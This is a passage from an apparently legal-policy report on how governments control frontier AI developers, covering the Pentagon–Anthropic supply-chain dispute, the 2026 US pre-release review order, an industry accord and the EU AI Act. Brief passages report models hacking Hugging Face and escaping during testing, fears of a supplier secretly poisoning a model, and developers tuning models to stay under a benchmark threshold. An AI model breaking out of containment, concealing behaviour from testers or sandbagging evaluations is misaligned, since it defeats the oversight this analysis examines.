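| A foreign investor takes 5 percent and a board seat | Yes, if the developer handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data | Only if the investor gains material influence |
| The developer sells a model's weights to a foreign company | Only if the sale amounts to a sale of a business | Yes, as a purchase of an asset |
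| The developer stops safety testing or refuses military work | No | No |
| The founder dismisses the board | No, unless a foreign person gains control | No, unless someone gains control or material influence |

Foreign investment may give CFIUS some control over frontier AI developers. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, and other frontier developers also have foreign shareholders. But the law allows the committee to impose conditions only for risks that arise from the transaction. It could bar a Gulf investor from accessing OpenAI's model weights, but it could not properly use a small foreign stake to require safety tests of every new model. Trying to do so would also give developers a reason to avoid foreign investors.

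When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain over the terms because a nonprofit controlled the company and they supervise charities. They would not have this power over a developer without a nonprofit parent.

The Dutch methods come closer to filling the gap, since neither required a sale. The Goods Availability Act let the minister act on how one company was managed, and as written, it applies to Dutch and foreign owners alike. But the Act exists to keep goods available in an emergency, so it fits a chip factory better than an AI model, which customers use as a service. A court might not accept that a risky model release threatens the supply of goods.

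The Enterprise Chamber can investigate a purely domestic company, but only at the request of someone entitled to ask. It judges whether the company is well run, which is a different question from whether its products are safe. For example, a board that skipped safety tests to release a profitable model sooner might still be serving its shareholders well.

A government that wants a veto over a company's conduct usually has to secure it in advance. A lease or supply contract can list the actions that require the government's consent, such as moving model weights abroad, replacing the head of security or ending service to a public agency. The requirement should apply whether or not the company changes hands, and it should bind the company that holds the weights as well as the subsidiary that signs the agreement.

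## Terms of use in government AI contracts, and the penalty for refusing them

A supply contract can give both the government and the company vetoes. Developers usually restrict how customers may use their models, and a government that accepts those restrictions needs the developer's consent for any use they forbid. In February 2026 the Pentagon refused to keep accepting two of Anthropic's restrictions. It dropped the company as a supplier, and the administration also tried to stop other agencies and military contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

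### What the supplier controls after the sale

US agencies generally buy commercial software under the license the supplier offers other customers, as long as the license is consistent with federal law. A developer's usage policy can therefore become part of a government contract. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

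The government and a developer may disagree about what a banned use covers. For example, US agencies have bought location data about Americans from commercial brokers and treated this as lawful, but a developer might consider it mass surveillance to have a model analyze such data on millions of people. In an ordinary federal contract, the government's contracting officer decides such a dispute first. The supplier must normally keep working while it appeals to a board or a court, so the government's interpretation can prevail for months or years. If the work is classified, the supplier may never learn of a use it would dispute. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

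Technical safeguards can give a supplier more control than its contract does. Anthropic trains its models to behave in certain ways, and its commercial service also has filters that can detect and block harmful activity. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, kept the training but had only a monitor instead of the filters. The monitor recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. In 2025, the commercial safeguards caused the standard version of Claude to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

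A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but for Pentagon systems, Anthropic only delivered the model. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and each replacement had to pass tests by the Pentagon and outside cloud providers. A buyer can also ask for the right to keep its current version for a fixed period and for notice before the supplier stops supporting it.

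Both sides have reasons to want an audit. The supplier wants to know whether the customer is respecting the limits on use, and the customer wants to know whether the model has hidden faults. A reviewer with a security clearance could check a sample of the logs without showing them to the supplier. Without something like this, the supplier largely has to trust the customer to obey a ban on surveillance.

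Subcontractors complicate these terms. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and defense contractors built Claude into their own products. Anthropic's limits bound the Pentagon only because the platform companies passed them on. A partner that forgets to pass on a developer's limits may promise the government a use that the developer has forbidden. The government can also have difficulty getting a model removed, because it may have no contract with the developer.

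The government's strongest ordinary right is termination for convenience, which lets an agency end a standard federal contract at any time without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. The agency pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the supplier's expected profit. The supplier has no matching right to leave. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of contract outside the usual purchasing rules, so its exit terms depended on what the parties had negotiated. Even so, the Pentagon had ordinary ways to stop buying. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observed that the Pentagon chose a rarely used security law instead of winding down the relationship in one of those ways.

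### Three ways to write the use clause

A contract can ban named uses, allow any lawful use, or allow any lawful use while leaving the supplier in charge of technical safeguards.

| Clause | Who decides a borderline case | What can stop a use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named uses | The contracting officer first, then a board or court | The supplier's objection, if it finds out | A lawful operation may breach the contract |
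| Any lawful use | Government lawyers, unless someone can sue | The law | The supplier has no say where the law is silent |
| Lawful use with technical safeguards | In practice, whoever runs the safeguards | A refusal by the model or a filter | The system may block an urgent and lawful task |

A ban on named uses is the only one of the three terms that forbids something the law allows, but a supplier that cannot see how the customer uses its model will struggle to enforce it. A supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" but still runs the filters can stop a task immediately, perhaps without anyone deciding whether the task was lawful. A negotiator who reads only the use clause may therefore misjudge who is in control. The contract should also settle who can change a filter, how quickly the supplier must respond to a mistaken refusal, and whether the customer can override it.

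What "any lawful use" permits also depends on whether the clause refers to the law at signing or the law at the time of use. In the second case, Congress or the Pentagon can widen the permitted uses without asking the supplier. Some important limits on military AI are departmental policies, which the defense secretary can rewrite.

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two bans applied throughout this period, and Lin's order mentions no sign that the Pentagon saw the bans as a security risk at the time.

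In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon could more easily wait out the first objection, which better models might resolve, than the second, which would remain until Congress acted.

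On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. From then on, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general policy. The two sides kept exchanging draft language while airing their views in public.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

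Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic understood that the military makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He also said that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

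Taken literally, that last order would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the contract. Amazon, for example, sells cloud services to the military and also supplies much of Anthropic's computing.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal.

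### What OpenAI accepted, and a draft federal clause

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. The full contract is not public, but OpenAI published extracts and, a few days later, an amendment. These allow the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, but state that it will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's ban, this clause does not prohibit a fully autonomous weapon that satisfies those rules. OpenAI maintained that the contract relies on the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it.

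The amended terms on surveillance are stricter and prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This comes close to banning a specific use, but the clause also refers to existing law, and the word "intentional" leaves room for argument about data an agency collects incidentally. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further agreement.

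OpenAI also kept control of the technology. It agreed to supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards and keep staff with security clearances involved. Cloud delivery limits the models' use in weapons, because a cloud model is harder to build into a drone that must work without a connection. The arrangement belongs in the third row of the table, with a named restriction on surveillance added. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater", though his company had just lost the customer to OpenAI. The published terms give OpenAI more practical means of stopping a use than Anthropic had on Pentagon systems, but less right to object to a lawful use of weapons.

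The General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, moved toward the second row in March 2026, when it published a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would let agencies use a system for any lawful government purpose and would stop the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The contractor would also have to answer for the developer behind the product, which would be difficult for a reseller, since it cannot retrain the model it sells. A developer that sells to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies could face incompatible duties, because a safeguard that one contract protects might breach the other.

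### Two legal routes to a designation

A supply-chain-risk designation bars a supplier from specified government systems or contracts. Hegseth's March 3 determination rested on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers would tamper with military computer systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

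| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation of a product |
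| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None in advance under the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in urgent cases |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with the less intrusive measures considered | Yes |
| Court | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

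Under both laws, the official must first get advice from inside the agency. The Pentagon's regulations for the 2010 law require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. The 2018 law calls for a joint recommendation from the agency's heads of purchasing and information technology.

The difference in the first and second columns shaped the outcome, though it may look slight. An American company can dispute that it is an "adversary" but not that it is a "person". "Subvert" also suggests something underhand, while "manipulate" can be read more neutrally.

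Neither statute lets the defense secretary ban contractors from all business with a supplier. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers also said that, under a general license, contractors could use it to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The designation under the 2010 law was therefore much narrower than Hegseth's post.

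### The same facts in two courts

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On March 26, Lin granted a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. Under the injunction, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

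The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. The court acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk, in the text reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war. They weighed that concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Although the other designation was suspended, this one stayed in force and was enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon purchases.

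At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the third judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

Lin gave her final ruling first, on August 27. The Pentagon's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped defending that claim because Anthropic had no access to deployed models. It argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

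Lin found that this did not meet the 2010 law's definition, because Anthropic had openly insisted on its terms and the government had no specific reason to expect sabotage. She also found procedural failures. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence, and nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

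She also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for protected speech and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The main evidence on the speech claim was officials' own statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Michael had written that the risk rose when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his authority, along with some claims against particular agencies.

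The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by a 2–1 vote. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorized national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the company had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

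The judges disagreed mainly over motive. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control skillfully, without requiring bad intent. It held that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Henderson replied in her dissent that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

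The courts' conclusions on the two statutes can be reconciled because Congress worded the statutes differently, but their conclusions on speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to the refusal of an essential contract term. There is evidence for both. Hegseth had required "any lawful use" from every supplier weeks before the ultimatum, so Anthropic would probably have lost the work even if it had kept quiet. The requirement explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth tried to forbid other businesses from dealing with it. Lin's account of that decision is more convincing.

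The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's safeguards can block a task directly, which Anthropic's usage policy could not do on Pentagon systems. OpenAI has some protection because the Pentagon agreed to the safeguards. However, Katsas referred to functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized", so a supplier might be at risk if it and the Pentagon later disagreed about what the contract allows.

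On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

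### The buyer's case and the supplier's case

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander may have only minutes to act and cannot consult a supplier about whether an operation fits its usage policy. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception. Unlike a company's chief executive, a president who misuses military power can be voted out. If several suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

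The Pentagon also reasonably worries that a supplier with strong objections to some military work has a motive to train its next model to avoid it. The Pentagon might not detect this, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, and tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the Pentagon.

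These points are good reasons to refuse Anthropic's terms but weaker reasons to designate the company. Any developer could hide a fault in a model, and the Pentagon tests new models before using them. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its objections openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, whereas a saboteur would be more likely to accept the contract and say nothing.

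The Pentagon's best practical argument is about subcontractors. Canceling its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael had not raised this problem in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with it. For example, the government can suspend or debar a contractor, which also restricts most subcontracts above $45,000. But those procedures are slower and require the government to give its reasons, and refusing a contract term would not normally be grounds for using them. Telling contractors to keep Claude out of Pentagon work would have been simpler, and the government's own lawyers had accepted that the Pentagon could do this without relying on the 2010 law.

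Anthropic's strongest argument is that a customer who dislikes the terms can leave, so the state has no need to punish the supplier. The punishment also affects people outside the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Thirty-eight AI specialists from major companies told Lin's court that the measures discouraged open debate about AI's risks. In the D.C. Circuit, the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred a company without the process debarment requires.

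Penalizing suppliers for insisting on limits also has a practical drawback for the military. Developers know more than anyone about where their models fail. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was partly about product quality, and a buyer should want to hear it. If a supplier risks a designation by insisting on a limit on such weapons, the next one may agree to every lawful use without disclosing its doubts.

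The Pentagon's case is stronger against a supplier that can interrupt a running system than against one that states its limits before the sale. A court could protect both sides' interests if it let the government refuse any terms but required evidence of likely interference before the government labels the supplier a risk. Lin's ruling comes close to this position. The D.C. Circuit requires much less evidence, reasoning that judges should defer to the executive on national security.

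### The customer left anyway

Lin's August ruling came six months to the day after Trump's announcement. The Pentagon had spent most of that time removing Claude. A March 5 memo had given its departments 180 days, until September 1, to take Anthropic's products off all their systems. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using them, including in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing military data.

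But the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the White House discussed working with it. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used the model, and it is unclear how that fits with the Pentagon's later statement. Lin treated the government's continued interest as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. That interest may also show that a supplier with a unique product can keep some bargaining power after losing its main contract.

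The California injunction stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban and protected Anthropic's sales to military contractors for unrelated work. But no judge ordered the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and the company did not ask for that. Even if the full D.C. Circuit overturns the remaining designation, Anthropic would regain only the right to compete for contracts, and it would face the same "any lawful use" requirement that it refused in February.

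A supplier that wants to keep a limit on use therefore needs a customer who also values that limit, or a product that the customer cannot easily replace. It can still negotiate before signing how the contract would end. It could ask for a paid transition period, a date by which each side must return or delete the other's material, and a requirement to take disputes about permitted use to a named senior official before either side acts. The government should want a transition period too. When Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security, he required it in the same post to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

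## Government review of models before release

A supply contract covers only what one customer does with a model. A government worried about how others might use the model has to act before release, while the developer still controls all access. The United States has set up a process for reviewing models before release but has not passed a law requiring developers to submit to it.

### The order of June 2, 2026

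President Trump created the review through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3, the part that matters to developers, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that passes a threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order's wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold, but Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, interprets it to mean that the director also decides on individual models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently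 fall outside the order.

The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out that the government can therefore widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who also get early access. The partners are meant to use the model to find and fix weaknesses, particularly in critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The order does not specify who decides if the developer and the government want different partners.

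The order places the government's 30-day access period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". If the partners then had the model for another 30 days, the public would wait 60 days from the start of the review. Other accounts of the timing differ. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says the government gets access up to 30 days before a broader release, and several later reports say the period ends at public release. A draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even 30 days is a long time in this market, where OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on July 9 and was close to releasing its successor, Astra, by early September.

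The order has no approval step. Officials do not have to issue a decision when the 30 days end, and section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a license, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days later.

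Section 5 also prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order. A developer that wants to hold officials to the 30 days or the promised confidentiality should therefore get a signed agreement before handing anything over.

### From the Commerce Department to the NSA

The government was already testing models before release. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give early access to their models to a Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) joined them in May 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). The office has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority, according to The Next Web, so it depends on the developers' cooperation.

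The order did not end these agreements, but it gave an intelligence agency, the NSA, sole authority over the most important decision, which is whether a model is covered. The May draft had left out the commerce secretary, but the signed version requires the other departments to consult the secretary through the agency that houses the testing center. A developer may now have to deal with two groups of testers.

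There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more about hacking than a small civilian office does, and it can compare a model's abilities with secret government techniques. Publishing the benchmark would also let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But the NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's most capable model itself, so it may want early access for its own operations and might prefer that rivals not get the same model soon afterward. The order calls for rules on how the government uses a model under review, but leaves open whether those rules must forbid operational use.

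Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The government could meet part of her objection by having the NSA run the secret tests and a civilian agency make the decisions and answer to Congress for them.

### The framework that nobody may copy

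The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials showed the text to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

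The public's information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the August meeting, reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves developers less time to fix any problems.

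Secure storage matters because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, the review gives the federal government a pre-release copy of the model. The order provides only for "access", which a developer could offer from its own servers without handing over the weights. A developer that does hand over a copy should ask where the government will keep it, who may use it and when officials will delete it.

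高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were jointly leading work on the framework. No single office is in charge, so a developer that satisfies one of them cannot be sure that the other two agree.

Models with published weights are exempt from review, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending review to open models. They could probably do this without a new order, since the June text doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

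Exempting open models is hard to defend on security grounds, because the government can prevent harm from published weights only before release. However, a voluntary American program would do little about Chinese developers, which lead in open models. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". Including open models would therefore mainly burden American companies such as Meta and Nvidia.

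The framework also lacks a process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar cases. Those models escaped during testing, so a review that starts when a model is nearly finished would come too late to prevent such accidents.

OpenAI is the only company publicly known to have used the review since August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had examined Astra, the first model OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cyber capability. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The government also examined GPT-5.6 and a Google cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before it finished the framework.

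Pressure to publish the framework has not worked. Advocacy groups asked the president to release it in a letter dated September 9 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there has been no sign of publication since. The NSA has a reasonable case for hiding its hacking tests, but it is much harder to see why the government should hide the procedure, such as whom a developer contacts and how long the review takes. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be joining.

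### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. Trump published the text, which is one page plus signatures.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company should set up:

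1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

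The accord covers more risks than the June order and starts during training, so it addresses the kind of accident that the framework misses. But it gives the government no right to information. The auditors report to the company's board, and the companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings. The fourth layer is also more independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls the election of the directors who would sit on the committee.

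The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties but mentions possible future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The text had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), the companies will also publish a plan for technical controls, including controls on cyber and biological risks, by the end of December. The companies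 also set a January date for board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because auditors must be in place a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The public promise may still have some legal effect. If a company falsely told customers that an outsider had audited its models, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive.

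### Can a developer refuse the review?

A developer that ignored the framework and released its model would not break any rule in the June order, so the government has no legal veto.

In practice, a developer that refuses a review risks losing other things it may need from the government, such as federal contracts, a lease on federal land or chip licenses for a data center abroad. Officials can also use export controls, as they did with Anthropic in June, after the Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply chain risk.

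The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence of how this pressure works. OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. Although it had a legal right to go ahead, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the planned date, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

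The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the review was becoming a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called it a system of soft compliance. 高 reported that, in her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

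They are right about the pressure, but "licensing" overstates how uniform it is. No developer is known to have been punished for refusing a review, so the threat of punishment is partly a guess. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, since government testers may find faults it missed and customers may trust a model more after an official review. Altman called the Astra review a "productive process" and wanted to work more closely with government testers as models improve. The pressure also depends on how much a company needs from the federal government. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified systems and has a lot to lose, while a Chinese developer with no federal business has very little to lose.

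The informal system is in some ways harder on developers than a license would be. An agency that denies a license normally has to issue a decision, which the applicant may be able to challenge, but when an official just asks a company to wait, the company has nothing to appeal. Informal clearance also offers little protection, because the Commerce Department could still restrict the model a week later. A developer should at least ask for a written record of when the review began, what concerns the testers raised and when they said they had no more. The record would not bind the government, but it could help in court if officials later changed their minds without new evidence.

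Informality also weakens the government's position, because its influence over a release depends on threats it may be unwilling or legally unable to carry out. If one large developer refused and faced no consequences, others would have less reason to agree.

### The European Union's binding powers

The EU AI Act makes cooperation compulsory. Its rules for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Cooley contrasts these public criteria with the classified American benchmark.

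Providers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to regulators. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation and ask for access to the model, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

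| | American review | September accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models above a secret threshold | Frontier models of the six signatories | General-purpose models, with extra duties above a public threshold |
| Who tests | Government officials | The companies and auditors they hire | The provider, and the Commission if it chooses |
| When | Before trusted partners get the model | During training and use | Provider's tests before and after release, Commission's usually after |
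| Penalty for refusing | None under the order | None | Fines |

The Commission does not approve models in advance, so the EU has no veto over a first release either. A provider that has met its duties can launch without waiting for the Commission. The US government's review comes earlier, which helps when a few days of public access could let attackers exploit a new capability. The Commission's powers are more useful when a problem appears later or when a provider does not want to cooperate.

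European law also covers open models that pose systemic risk. A recall would stop the provider from distributing such a model but would not remove copies people had already downloaded. The Commission controls only the European market, so a developer that disliked its demands could keep a model out of Europe and sell it everywhere else, although it would lose many customers.

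## Using export control law to stop access to a model

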